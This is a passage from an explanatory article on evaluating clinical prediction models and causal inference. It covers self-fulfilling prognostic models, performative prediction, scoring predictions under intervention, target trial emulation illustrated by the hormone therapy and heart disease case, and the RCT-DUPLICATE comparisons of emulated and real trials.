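Suppose *Y* = 1 means survival and the treatment lowers survival in neither group. The model is then certain to be self-fulfilling, provided that some patients in each group survive and some die. The new rule treats the group with the higher predicted survival. If doctors previously treated nobody, that group gains the treatment and its survival goes up. If they treated everybody, the other group loses the treatment and its survival goes down, so the rule harms patients whom the treatment was helping. Either way, the gap in survival between the groups widens, and the 2023 preprint shows algebraically that sensitivity and specificity both rise.

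These conditions do not include the model's AUC on past data, so a high AUC in development or external validation does not protect patients.

The pattern reverses when the model predicts a bad outcome and doctors treat the patients at high risk. Suppose that without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. A drug that halves the risk in the high-risk group prevents 15 heart attacks, but it also brings the two groups' risks closer together, so the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56.

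In this two-group setting, the old policy and the direction of the change in AUC are enough to tell harm from benefit:

| Doctors now treat | Doctors used to treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

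Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging, after the fact, a model that was deployed without a proper evaluation. The proof assumes two kinds of patients and doctors who treated either all of them or none, so it does not cover real patients, who vary more and were seldom all treated or all left untreated. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models occurred with ordinary treatment effects, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The paper used no patient data, so it does not show how often this happens in hospitals.

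### What calibration would show

A calibration check would have caught the problem in the invented example, because the model predicted 40% survival for group A and only 10% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues have a theorem about this too. If the model was calibrated on past data, its error after launch equals the change in each group's survival:

*change in survival = [π_f(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)]*

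The first bracket is the change in treatment and the second is the treatment's effect. For group A, their product is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.30. The model stays calibrated only if the product is zero in both groups, so in each group either doctors did not change the treatment or the treatment made no difference. Either way, launching the model did not change patients' outcomes, so a model that stays calibrated may be useless for treatment decisions, though it could still help families plan.

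Any effect, good or bad, therefore causes miscalibration after launch. The direction of the gap between observed and predicted outcomes in each group is more informative, but the gap measures the new rule's effect only if nothing else changed. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) explains when a similar comparison is valid for estimating the effect of a new treatment. The comparison uses a model fitted to earlier patients to predict how the treated patients would have done under standard care. Calibration can help check the assumptions behind that estimate, but the AUC alone may give no information about them.

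Retraining the model on recent data, the usual remedy for miscalibration, would make things worse here. The retrained model would predict 10% for group A and 60% for group B, and doctors would keep withholding treatment from group A. The model would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.77, but the recent records would contain no treated patients from group A and so no evidence of what the treatment could do for that group.

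### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is calibrated to the outcomes that follow when people act on it, and they show when repeated retraining leads to such a model. The retrained radiotherapy model is performatively stable, but stability concerns only prediction error, so a stable model can still do patients serious harm.

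A later review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), distinguishes between becoming accurate by learning the world as it is and becoming accurate by steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. In the invented example, the improvement comes entirely from steering. The original model's mean squared error, the average squared gap between its prediction and the 0-or-1 outcome, was 0.24 on past patients and is 0.21 after launch, although nobody changed the model and its prediction for group A is now badly wrong. The error fell because death became more likely in that group, which made its outcomes more predictable.

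A score that nobody sees has no such effects, as at the Boston hospitals that hid the Epic scores from staff. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is therefore too broad in holding that they occur whenever a prediction concerns people. Even when a score is visible, a small pilot may not reveal its effects. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how far results from a sample, such as an app's current users, carry over to everyone else when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the wider population does the opposite.

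One way to find out whether predictions alter outcomes is to hand them out at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing this before anyone trains a model, then comparing outcomes between people who got one prediction and people who got the other. In their simplest case, the number of people needed for each prediction is roughly

*N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)*

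where *s* is the sum of the two outcome rates and *d* is the difference between them. If doctors always followed the prediction, the radiotherapy example would need about 16 patients per prediction in group A, where the rates are 40% and 10%, and about 750 in group B, where they are 60% and 55%. Even these numbers are optimistic, because at that size the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, and a study would miss it about half the time. The ethical difficulty is plain: random predictions would mean withholding radiotherapy at random from patients it helps.

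### What to watch after launch

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that medical AI becomes less accurate as patients, equipment and clinical practice change, and that developers should routinely test for this. The decay is real and worth detecting, but a steady or rising AUC is no evidence that a model is safe. AUC may also fall because doctors are preventing the outcomes the model predicts. A change in accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate, but a hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would withdraw some that were saving lives.

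Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this changes how to interpret results such as the 2021 Epic validation. It probably doesn't explain the low AUC at Michigan, because the researchers there applied their alert threshold retrospectively.

They would rather have hospitals monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes. At the cancer centre, the share of group A receiving radiotherapy fell from 100% to zero and survival fell from 40% to 10%, and anyone tracking either figure would have asked why. They prefer a randomised trial to a before-and-after comparison, which can mislead, as in the single-centre Epic study. The trial would randomise caregivers' access to the model, as Cooper and colleagues proposed for pneumonia.

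To interpret these figures, we need to know what doctors did with the model's advice. Hospital records usually include the treatment a patient received, but *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* points out that they may not show whether the doctor saw the recommendation or what the doctor intended. The overall rate at which doctors follow the advice is not enough either, because the effect of overruling the model depends on the patient. Suppose the radiotherapy doctors follow the model for 90% of the 200 patients and overrule it for the other 20. If those 20 are people in group A whom the doctors treat after all, they save six lives on average, but if they are people in group B who are refused treatment, one life is lost.

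### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

The cancer centre needed two predictions for each patient, survival with radiotherapy and survival without it. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. The target is *E(Y(a) | X)*, the average outcome among patients with characteristics *X* if they all received treatment *a*. If the centre had seen predictions that radiotherapy would raise survival from 10% to 40% in group A and from 55% to 60% in group B, nobody would have chosen to treat group B first.

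Ordinary prediction models can't supply these numbers, whichever way they handle treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, give examples of three common approaches:

- **Treatment as an input.** A New Zealand model built from over 400,000 patients gives a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Change the input to "no drugs" and her risk drops to 8%. The likely reason is confounding, because past high blood pressure led people to take the drugs and also raised their risk.
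- **Only treated patients.** A review found 58 studies predicting outcomes for patients on a heart-lung bypass machine. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet 11 said that their main aim was to help decide whom to put on it.
- **Treatment ignored.** The developers of QRISK3, the British heart risk model, ignored statins that people started during follow-up. Someone may look low-risk because similar people later took statins.

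The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data is another example of the third approach.

Developers can instead build the treatment's effect into the model, using either records adjusted for confounding or estimates from randomised trials. Repeat visits make this harder. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* describes a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 who starts a drug and returns with 130. A model that includes the drug's full effect and also takes the new reading as an input will count the same benefit twice. One remedy is to keep entering 140, the last reading before the drug, but this becomes impractical when treatments alter many inputs. The paper therefore also develops a model that starts from an ordinary prediction at the first visit and adds the causal effects of later changes. It tested these methods on the records of 4 million people in the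 UK.

### Scoring predictions for treatments that patients did not get

Testing such a model is also hard, because many patients in any set of records did not follow the treatment plan in question. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) cites a review in which none of 13 studies had assessed how well their interventional predictions performed. Scoring the model only on patients who followed the plan could mislead, because these patients may not be typical.

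The invented hospital from the pneumonia discussion left 100 of its 500 severe patients untreated, of whom 50 died, and 400 of its 500 mild patients, of whom 40 died. Suppose a model has no information on severity and predicts that any patient has a 30% risk of death without treatment. That is correct on average across all 1,000 patients. But only 90 of the 500 untreated patients died, or 18%, so the shortcut makes the model look much too pessimistic. A model that predicted 18% for everyone would look perfect.

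Inverse probability weighting corrects this:

1. Estimate each kind of patient's chance of following the plan. Here the chance of going untreated was 20% for severe patients and 80% for mild ones.
2. Set aside everyone who did not follow the plan, and count each remaining patient as one divided by that chance. Each untreated severe patient counts as 5 people and each untreated mild patient as 1.25.
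3. Score the model on the weighted patients. The 100 severe patients now stand for all 500, and so do the 400 mild ones. Weighted deaths are 50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

The model itself never needs to know the severity, but the validation data must include it.

Keogh and van Geloven extend this to plans that last for years, such as never having a liver transplant. They cut off each patient's record at transplant, because the patient is no longer following the plan. They weight the patients who are still waiting by the inverse of their probability of having gone without a transplant until then, given their medical history so far. Someone with a 40% probability counts as 2.5 people. They then calculate calibration, discrimination and prediction error on the weighted records in the usual ways. They call the results counterfactual performance, although in Pearl's terms the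 question is interventional.

They applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019, using 70% of the data to build the models and 30% to test them. The average predicted risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, both close to the weighted observed rates. The c-index, a measure of discrimination related to the AUC but used for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.75 for predictions without a transplant and only 0.56 for predictions with one. The models were fairly good at identifying who would deteriorate without a new liver but barely able to identify who would do well with one, and allocating livers requires both.

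Using the wrong score can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) simulated patients, about half of whom started a treatment, and compared two models for predicting outcomes if nobody were treated. By ordinary squared error on the observed outcomes, a standard model did better (2.9) than one designed for the no-treatment question (5.5). On the outcomes that would have occurred without treatment, the standard model did worse, with an error of 3.6 compared with 1.0. The weighted score recovered these true errors.

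The results on real data were less clear. Boyer and colleagues used a US heart study with 4,149 eligible participants to predict cardiovascular risk if nobody took statins. They estimated prediction error by weighting, by modelling the error directly, and with a "doubly robust" estimator that combines the two and is correct if either of its component models is. The model designed for the question had the lower estimated error under all three methods, though by no more than about one standard error. Estimates of its squared error ranged from 0.085 to 0.099. They should differ only by chance if the estimators' component models are right, so Boyer and colleagues concluded that at least one of those component models was probably wrong.

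These scores therefore depend on assumptions that an ordinary AUC does not need. The model for the weights must be correct, and the three conditions from the pneumonia case (consistency, no unmeasured confounding and positivity) must hold in the validation data. In further simulations, Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated these assumptions. The scores became biased, but they were less biased than the shortcut in 58 of 64 comparisons.

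None of this would have helped the cancer centre if it had only its own records, because it had treated everybody, which violated positivity. To learn what would happen to group A without radiotherapy, it would have needed a randomised trial or records from hospitals that had left some of these patients untreated.

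## Hormone therapy and heart disease: how target trial emulation works

Researchers who have records of both treated and untreated patients can still draw wrong conclusions if they compare the two groups in a way that no trial could. This happened with hormone therapy after menopause. The later reanalysis is a standard example of target trial emulation, in which researchers write the protocol for the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then imitate each part using existing data.

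### Protection that a trial did not find

Women take oestrogen, combined with a progestin if they still have a uterus, to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. From the 1980s, observational studies suggested that it also protected the heart. The most influential was the Nurses' Health Study, which began in 1976 with 121,700 American nurses and sent them a questionnaire every two years. As Taubes (2007) recounted in the *New York Times*, its researchers reported in 1985 that women taking oestrogen had a third as many heart attacks as women who were not taking it.

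A later report on the same nurses was more cautious but still favourable. In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000) followed 70,533 women for up to 20 years and identified 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. After adjustment for age, weight, smoking and other risk factors, women taking hormones had 0.61 times the risk of women who had never taken them (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71). The figure for oestrogen combined with progestin was 0.64.

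The Women's Health Initiative tested estrogen plus progestin in a randomised trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, when about 6 million American women were taking the combination. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, about three years early, because the overall risks, including breast cancer, exceeded the benefits. Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003) reported the final coronary results as hazard ratios in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*. The hazard ratio here is the rate of coronary events in the hormone group divided by the rate in the placebo group, so 1 means no difference. It was 1.24 overall (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54), with 39 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones and 33 per 10,000 on placebo. In the first year it was 1.81, with a total of 42 cases in the hormone group and 23 in the placebo group.

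The excess in the first year was probably not due to chance, because an earlier trial in women who already had heart disease had found the same pattern. According to the review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, the hazard ratio in that trial was 1.52 in the first year and 0.99 overall.

### How an early harm dropped out of sight

Confounding was one possible explanation, because the nurses who took hormones were leaner and smoked less than those who didn't. But adjusting for these and other risk factors only moved the estimate from 0.54 to 0.61, and adding diet, aspirin and exercise moved it to 0.64. Unmeasured differences may have remained, but the comparison also had a flaw that adjusting for smoking or weight could not fix.

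"Current users" included women who had been taking hormones for years. If hormones cause heart attacks soon after women start taking them, the most susceptible women leave the group early, and the remaining long-term users are those who tolerated the treatment. A researcher who began counting in the sixth year of the trial would have found 28 coronary cases in the hormone group and 37 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 0.70, and might have concluded that hormones protect the heart. Manson and colleagues warned against that reading, partly because earlier heart attacks could have removed susceptible women from the hormone group.

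The two-yearly questionnaires made the problem worse. Prentice (2008), in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, explains that a nurse who started hormones between questionnaires counted as a non-user until the next one, and permanently if she stopped before it arrived. A heart attack in her first months of treatment was therefore added to the non-users' total. Grodstein and colleagues had looked for an early increase in risk and found the opposite, a relative risk of 0.40 in the first year of use. That figure was based on only nine cases, and they warned that they could conclude little about the first months from their data.

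### The nurses' data as a series of trials

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, used the nurses' records to imitate the Women's Health Initiative trial. They selected 34,575 women who resembled the trial's participants and treated each two-year period as a separate small trial. In each period, they classified every eligible woman as an initiator, who started oestrogen plus progestin, or a non-initiator, and followed both groups forward. A woman who did not start in one period could enter the next, so she could take part up to eight times. The researchers used other information in the records to estimate when each initiator had started.

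| Hazard ratio for coronary disease | Women's Health Initiative | Nurses, reanalysed |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | about 1.5 | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) |
| Whole follow-up | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) |
| Less than 10 years since menopause | 0.89 | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) |
| Longer since menopause | 1.22 (10–19 years), 1.71 (20 or more) | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) |

(The trial's figure for the first two years is a crude calculation from its 80 cases on hormones and 51 on placebo.)

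The reanalysis no longer showed the apparent protection of about 36%, and it showed an early excess of heart disease close to the trial's. This resolves most of the conflict with the trial. However, the confidence interval for the first two years includes 1, so the reanalysis alone would not have established harm. Its estimate for the whole follow-up is also still lower than the trial's.

Hernán and colleagues thought that the remaining discrepancy came largely from differences in length of follow-up and in how long after menopause the women started hormones. The second explanation is plausible but unproven, because the difference between early and late starters could have been due to chance in the nurses' data (*p* = 0.08) and was not statistically significant in the trial either. A later emulation gives little support to the idea that hormones protect women who start young, at least at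 first. Johansson, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, studied 919,614 Swedish women aged 50 to 58. Over two years, those who started oral oestrogen plus progestin had a hazard ratio for ischaemic heart disease of 1.21 (1.00 to 1.46).

### The protocol

Hernán and Robins (2016) describe the general method in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*. Their example is a trial of hormone therapy and breast cancer whose protocol has seven parts.

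| Component | In the example | What goes wrong if it is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Within five years of menopause, no history of cancer, no hormones for two years | Analysts select patients by what happened to them later |
| Treatment strategies | Start oestrogen plus progestin and continue unless a clot, heart attack or cancer occurs; or never take hormones | "Users" mixes new starters with women who have tolerated the drug for years |
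| Assignment | Random, and known to the patient | Nobody works out what led to treatment, so the analysis cannot adjust for it |
| Follow-up | From assignment until breast cancer, death, loss of contact or five years | One group gets a period in which its members cannot have the outcome |
| Outcome | Breast cancer diagnosed by an oncologist | A billing code for a suspected cancer counts as a cancer |
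| Causal contrast | Effect of assignment; effect of following the strategy | Readers cannot tell how the estimate treats women who stopped |
| Analysis plan | Compare five-year risks, adjusting for what affects adherence and loss of contact | Analysts adjust for things that the treatment itself changed |

The first six components together define the estimand. The data limit which trial researchers can imitate. If the ideal trial would exclude women with calcifications in the breast, but an insurance database records only that a mammogram took place, the researchers must decide whether a trial that includes those women would still be useful. They also cannot imitate a placebo. Doctors know who takes hormones and may examine those women more often, and so find more cancers even if the drug caused none. Deaths from an independent registry are less affected by this problem.

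The original comparison of current users with never-users has no counterpart in this table because no trial can assign a woman to have been taking hormones for the past six years. The review *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (2024) reports that a common explanation for the conflict with the trial is that the observational comparisons did not match any possible target trial.

### Time zero

In a trial, a patient meets the entry criteria, is assigned a treatment and begins follow-up at the same moment, which Hernán and Robins call time zero. Researchers who work from records have to choose time zero themselves. If the three events happen at different times, the treated group can gain what epidemiologists call immortal time, a stretch of follow-up that patients must survive to count as treated.

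Suppose 2,000 patients leave hospital, and a drug has no effect. In the first six months, 200 die. Doctors then start the drug in half of the 1,800 survivors, chosen at random. Over the next six months, 10% of each half die, which is 90 patients in each.

An analyst who starts the clock at discharge and classifies patients by whether they *ever* took the drug gets this result:

- **Users:** 90 deaths among 900 patients, or 10%.
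- **Non-users:** 200 + 90 = 290 deaths among 1,100 patients, or 26%.

A useless drug seems to prevent more than 60% of deaths because the 200 people who died in the first six months, before they could start treatment, were all counted as non-users. If follow-up starts at six months, when treatment begins, the death rate is 10% in both groups.

The practical guide *Target trial emulation* describes a published study of anti-inflammatory painkillers and heart attacks in elderly people that made the same mistake. Patients needed two prescriptions to count as exposed, but follow-up began at the first. Anyone who died between the two was left out of the exposed group, while unexposed patients could die at any time and still be counted. The study reported similar heart attack rates in both groups, but because its design favoured the drug, this is weak evidence that the drug doesn't raise the risk.

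Choosing time zero is harder when a person qualifies repeatedly. A woman might meet the entry criteria for a hormone trial continuously from age 51 to 65. Researchers can use her first eligible date, pick one at random or, as with the nurses, enter her in a new trial each time she qualifies. Entering her repeatedly uses more of the data, but researchers must account for her repeated appearances when they calculate margins of error. Johansson and colleagues ran 138 such trials, one for each month. The first had only 331 women starting hormones and eight cardiovascular events, far too few to analyse alone.

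### Strategies that look the same at first

Even with a carefully chosen time zero, a woman's data can fit more than one strategy. A realistic strategy allows a delay, since a woman who decides to take hormones may need tests first. If the strategies are "start within three months" and "never start", a woman who dies untreated in the second month was following both.

Hernán and Robins describe a three-step solution that also works for the invented drug. Here, the strategies are "start by the six-month visit" and "never start", and follow-up starts at discharge.

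1. **Cloning.** Copy all 2,000 patients, and put one copy in each group. The 200 early deaths now count in both groups.
2. **Censoring.** Stop following a copy when the patient departs from its strategy. At six months, the "start" group loses the 900 survivors who did not get the drug, and the "never" group loses the 900 who did.
3. **Weighting.** Apply inverse probability weights to the remaining copies, as in the liver transplant study. Each survivor had a 50% chance of getting the drug, so each remaining copy counts as two people.

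Each group then has 200 early deaths and 90 × 2 = 180 later ones, or 380 among 2,000 patients. The risk is 19% in both groups, as it should be for a drug that has no effect.

If doctors had preferred to treat healthier survivors, the weights would have to depend on each patient's health at six months. The method therefore requires good records from both before and after time zero.

### Being assigned a treatment and taking it

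The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a strategy, whatever people do afterwards. The per-protocol effect is the effect of following it. The two can differ a great deal. In the Women's Health Initiative, 42% of the hormone group and 38% of the placebo group stopped taking their pills, and some women on placebo got hormones from their own doctors. The overall hazard ratio of 1.24 is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it probably understates the pills' effect on women who keep taking them. When Manson and colleagues stopped counting events six months after a woman departed from her assigned treatment, the ratio rose to 1.50.

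They advised caution about that figure because women who stop taking their pills may differ in their risk of heart disease from those who continue. Random assignment does not prevent this difference, so even a real trial needs adjustment for confounding to estimate a per-protocol effect.

Ordinary regression is often unsuitable for that adjustment. In an example from *Target trial emulation*, cholesterol readings influence whether a patient stays on a statin, but the statin also lowers cholesterol. Ignoring cholesterol leaves the estimate confounded, while holding it constant removes part of the drug's benefit. Inverse probability weighting avoids both problems by using each reading only to estimate the patient's chance of continuing treatment. Hernán and colleagues applied it to the nurses' data, and the hazard ratio for the first two years rose from 1.42 to 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66).

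Patients in observational records were not assigned to treatments, so the closest equivalent of an intention-to-treat analysis compares people who started a treatment with people who did not. This comparison is impossible with cloning, because both groups contain the same patients at the start.

Prentice and Hernán's team disagreed about whether the intention-to-treat or the per-protocol effect deserves more trust. Hernán and colleagues argued that intention-to-treat estimates can be inappropriate for studying a drug's safety, because a harmful drug will look nearly harmless if most people soon stop taking it. Prentice replied that only the intention-to-treat comparison in a randomised trial guarantees comparable groups at the outset, and that researchers still know too little about why people stop treatment to model it with confidence. Both points are right. A woman who intends to take the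 pills for years needs the per-protocol effect, but the evidence for it will nearly always be weaker.

### Confounding, and the authority of the word "trial"

Even a perfect protocol cannot remove bias from confounders that nobody recorded. In the Swedish study, Johansson and colleagues adjusted for age, education, region, country of birth and the use of drugs for hypertension, heart disease and diabetes, among other things, but not for smoking or body weight, the main factors behind the adjustment in the original nurses' study. If Swedish women who start hormones are also leaner and smoke less than those who don't, the true hazard ratio would be higher than 1.21.

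Hernán and Robins suggest several ways to look for such trouble, though none can rule it out:

- Emulate the reverse trial, in which current users either stop or continue. If starting hormones and stopping them both seem to lower risk, at least one comparison is unfair.
- Repeat the analysis for an outcome that the treatment should not affect, such as brain cancer. An apparent effect suggests that the groups differed from the beginning.
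- Do the same with a treatment that doctors prescribe for similar reasons but that should have no effect on the outcome.

The Women's Health Initiative allowed an unusually direct check because it also followed women outside the trial. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) compared the trial with 53,054 of these women, recruited from the same population. According to Prentice's later commentary, the results from the two groups agreed closely on coronary disease once the analysis allowed the hazard ratio to change with time since starting hormones. A gap remained for stroke, presumably because of confounding. Without the trial, researchers could not have known that this change to the analysis worked well for coronary disease but less well for stroke.

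Prentice asked whether anyone would have identified the early coronary risk without the trial. Hernán and colleagues published their reanalysis six years after the trial stopped, when everyone knew what a successful emulation should find. One such success is weak evidence that the method would get an unknown answer right, and judging that takes many comparisons with trials. This is the core of the worry that the term "target trial" makes observational studies seem more credible than they have been shown to be.

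Many studies that called themselves target trial emulations never specified their target trial, according to reviews cited in *Target trial emulation*. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, a reporting guideline that Hernán helped to write, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues (2025) advise against the term "emulated trial" because readers may mistake the study for a randomised one.

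Defenders do not claim that emulation replaces randomisation. Hernán and Robins argue that many decisions have to be made without a trial, and that an explicit protocol shows how far a study falls short of the ideal one. Cashin and colleagues add that the framework should remove biases that come from misusing the data, so researchers can concentrate on confounding, measurement error and missing data. This is a good defence of the method, but it also means that calling a study a trial emulation does not guarantee evidence as strong as a trial's. Readers still have to judge whether the data can answer the question set out in the protocol.

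### What a simulator would have to specify

A learned simulator of patients needs the same details before anyone can check its answer to "should this woman take hormones?" The action it simulates must be something she can do today, such as starting a particular pill and continuing unless she develops a clot. If the model's input is instead "currently taking hormones", and its developers trained it on records like the nurses', switching that input from no to yes repeats the comparison of long-term users with never-users. The model could then predict that her coronary risk would fall by almost 40%.

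The model should use everything recorded up to the start time and nothing later. If developers label each training record with the treatment that the patient eventually received, every patient labeled as treated will have survived until treatment began, and the model's estimate of the drug's benefit will wrongly include that survival.

The comparator needs just as much care. "No hormones" could mean never taking them, or waiting and starting next year if the symptoms get worse. These strategies have different risks, and a simulator that doesn't distinguish them will average over whatever the untreated women in its training data did next.

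## How often emulated trials match real ones: RCT-DUPLICATE and its successors

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which used American insurance records to emulate 30 completed drug trials and two that were still running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, funded the project and employed four of the paper's authors.

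### Thirty-two trials rebuilt from insurance claims

The team chose trials that they had a good chance of reproducing with insurance claims. The drugs, outcomes and main entry criteria had to be identifiable in the claims, which also had to include enough patients for each emulation to have at least as much statistical power as its trial.

The emulations compared people starting one drug with people starting another. To make the groups comparable, the team used propensity score matching. They used more than 100 recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of getting the drug under study, then paired each patient who got it with a patient who had almost the same probability but got the comparison drug. For the ten placebo-controlled trials, the team replaced the placebo with a drug they expected not to affect the outcome.

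The RCT-DUPLICATE researchers first counted patients and checked that matching balanced the groups, then registered a full protocol before comparing outcomes between the drugs. This order kept them from trying several analyses and reporting the one closest to the trial. But for the 30 completed trials, they already knew the results when they wrote the protocol.

### Three definitions of a match

Wang and Schneeweiss chose three yes-or-no measures of agreement in advance:

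- **Statistical significance:** the estimates and confidence intervals of both studies lie on the same side of "no effect", so a regulator would probably have drawn the same conclusion. The team also counted partial agreement, where a trial set out to show that a drug was no worse than another and the emulation met that standard but suggested it was better.
- **Estimate:** the emulation's estimate lies within the trial's 95% confidence interval.
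- **Standardised difference:** the gap between the two estimates is no larger than chance would usually produce. The formula is *z = (θ_trial − θ_emulation) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_emulation)*, where *θ* is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and *σ* is its standard error. The studies agree if *z* is between −1.96 and 1.96.

These measures can give different verdicts on the same pair.

| Trial | Trial's hazard ratio | Emulation's hazard ratio | Significance | Estimate | Standardised difference |
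|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPA-CKD (kidney disease) | 0.61 (0.51–0.72) | 0.80 (0.52–1.26) | No | No | Yes (−1.10) |
| TRANSCEND (blood pressure drug) | 0.92 (0.81–1.05) | 0.88 (0.81–0.96) | No | Yes | Yes (0.55) |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 1.13 (1.04–1.23) | No | No | No (−5.46) |

In DAPA-CKD, the drug cut the risk by 39%. The emulation's interval runs from a 48% reduction to a 26% increase, and the emulation passes the third test only because this interval is so wide. The trial and emulation estimates for TRANSCEND are nearly the same, but they fail the first test because only the emulation's estimate was statistically significant.

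Even a perfect emulation would not score 100%. When two studies estimate the same quantity, *z* stays within its limits 95% of the time. If the studies are equally precise, one study's estimate falls inside the other's confidence interval only about 83% of the time.

### The results, and two baselines

After seeing the results, the team divided the emulations into close and loose ones. A close emulation matched both the trial's comparison drug and its outcome at least moderately well, and matched at least one of them well. An emulation was also loose if the trial started treatment in hospital (where claims do not record drugs), first selected people who responded to one of the treatments, made people stop an existing treatment on entry, or used a drug whose effect took a long time to appear.

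| | All 32 | 16 close | 16 loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with trial results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Significance agreement (full or partial) | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference agreement | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The correlation is the least informative of these figures. It would be perfect even if every emulation exaggerated the benefit by the same proportion, and removing one or two unusual pairs gave values from 0.44 to 0.86. The spread of the differences is more useful. On average the emulations matched the trials almost exactly, but a trial's hazard ratio could easily be a third lower than its emulation's or nearly half again as high. An emulated hazard ratio of 0.80 is therefore compatible with a trial result from about 0.55 to 1.18. The range is this wide partly because the trials themselves are imprecise.

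The 66% for estimate agreement (21 of the 32 trials) should also be compared with a baseline. Predicting "no effect" every time would have landed inside the trial's confidence interval for 14 trials, and the emulations' estimates before propensity score matching would have done so for 13. Matching clearly helped. In the emulation of LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, it moved the hazard ratio from 0.57 to 0.82, and the trial had found 0.87.

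### Bias or a different question

A trial and its emulation can disagree because they had different estimands, even if the emulation was unbiased. A clear example is HORIZON, a trial of an osteoporosis drug, which found a hazard ratio for hip fracture of 0.59 over three years. Patients in ordinary care stopped treatment sooner, so their records mostly covered a shorter period. Wang and Schneeweiss's 2023 slides, *Emulating randomized clinical trials with non-randomized real-world evidence studies*, show that the trial and the emulation both gave 0.75 at 18 months.

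The slides also include a calculation for an asthma trial that compared a combination inhaler with a steroid inhaler alone. Suppose the combination raises the risk of a serious attack, with 58 attacks in the combination group and 44 in the steroid group, a ratio of 1.32. Half the patients were already taking the combination's second ingredient when they joined, and those assigned to the steroid alone had to stop it. If stopping raises their risk by half, their 22 attacks become 33. The steroid group then has 55 attacks, and the ratio falls to 1.05. The trial found a ratio of 1.07 and the emulation found 1.38. The calculation shows how a flawless trial and a flawless emulation could differ, but both intervals were wide, so it doesn't prove that stopping the drug caused the gap.

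Other mismatches look more like confounding. To emulate three placebo-controlled trials of newer diabetes drugs, researchers used a much cheaper, older type of drug in place of placebo. Richer patients may be more likely to get the expensive drug, and claims data contain little about income. In all three emulations, the new drug looked 9% to 19% better than it had in its trial.

When a trial and its emulation disagree, the trial may sometimes be the one with the unusual result. Two trials of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, with almost identical designs, found hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, while their emulations gave 0.75 and 0.67.

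Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, tried to measure how much of the disagreement came from differences in design. On their scale, 1 means the pairs differ only by chance, and the 29 pairs they could use scored 1.90. Adjusting for the close-or-loose label lowered this only to 1.72. Adjusting instead for three features (starting treatment in hospital, stopping an existing treatment and delayed effects) lowered it to 1.00, which would leave almost nothing for confounding to explain. However, they chose these features by comparing 1,024 models on the same 29 pairs, and two of the features occurred in just two pairs each. The finding is therefore a good hypothesis that still needs testing on other trials.

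Analysts' choices also affect the result. For ONTARGET, a blood pressure trial that found no difference between two drugs (1.01), RCT-DUPLICATE's emulation gave 0.83. According to the slides, another team using the same data sources got 1.0. ONTARGET counted as a close emulation, so a good match on the checklist does not guarantee that an emulation will reproduce the trial's result.

Researchers with no trial to compare against often rely on control outcomes, which the treatment should affect in a known way or not at all. RCT-DUPLICATE used 35 of these checks, and 83% gave the expected result. But the checks were poor at identifying bad emulations. Five of the six emulations with an unexpected result still agreed well with their trials, while three of the four worst mismatches, including IMPACT, passed their checks.

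### The wider record

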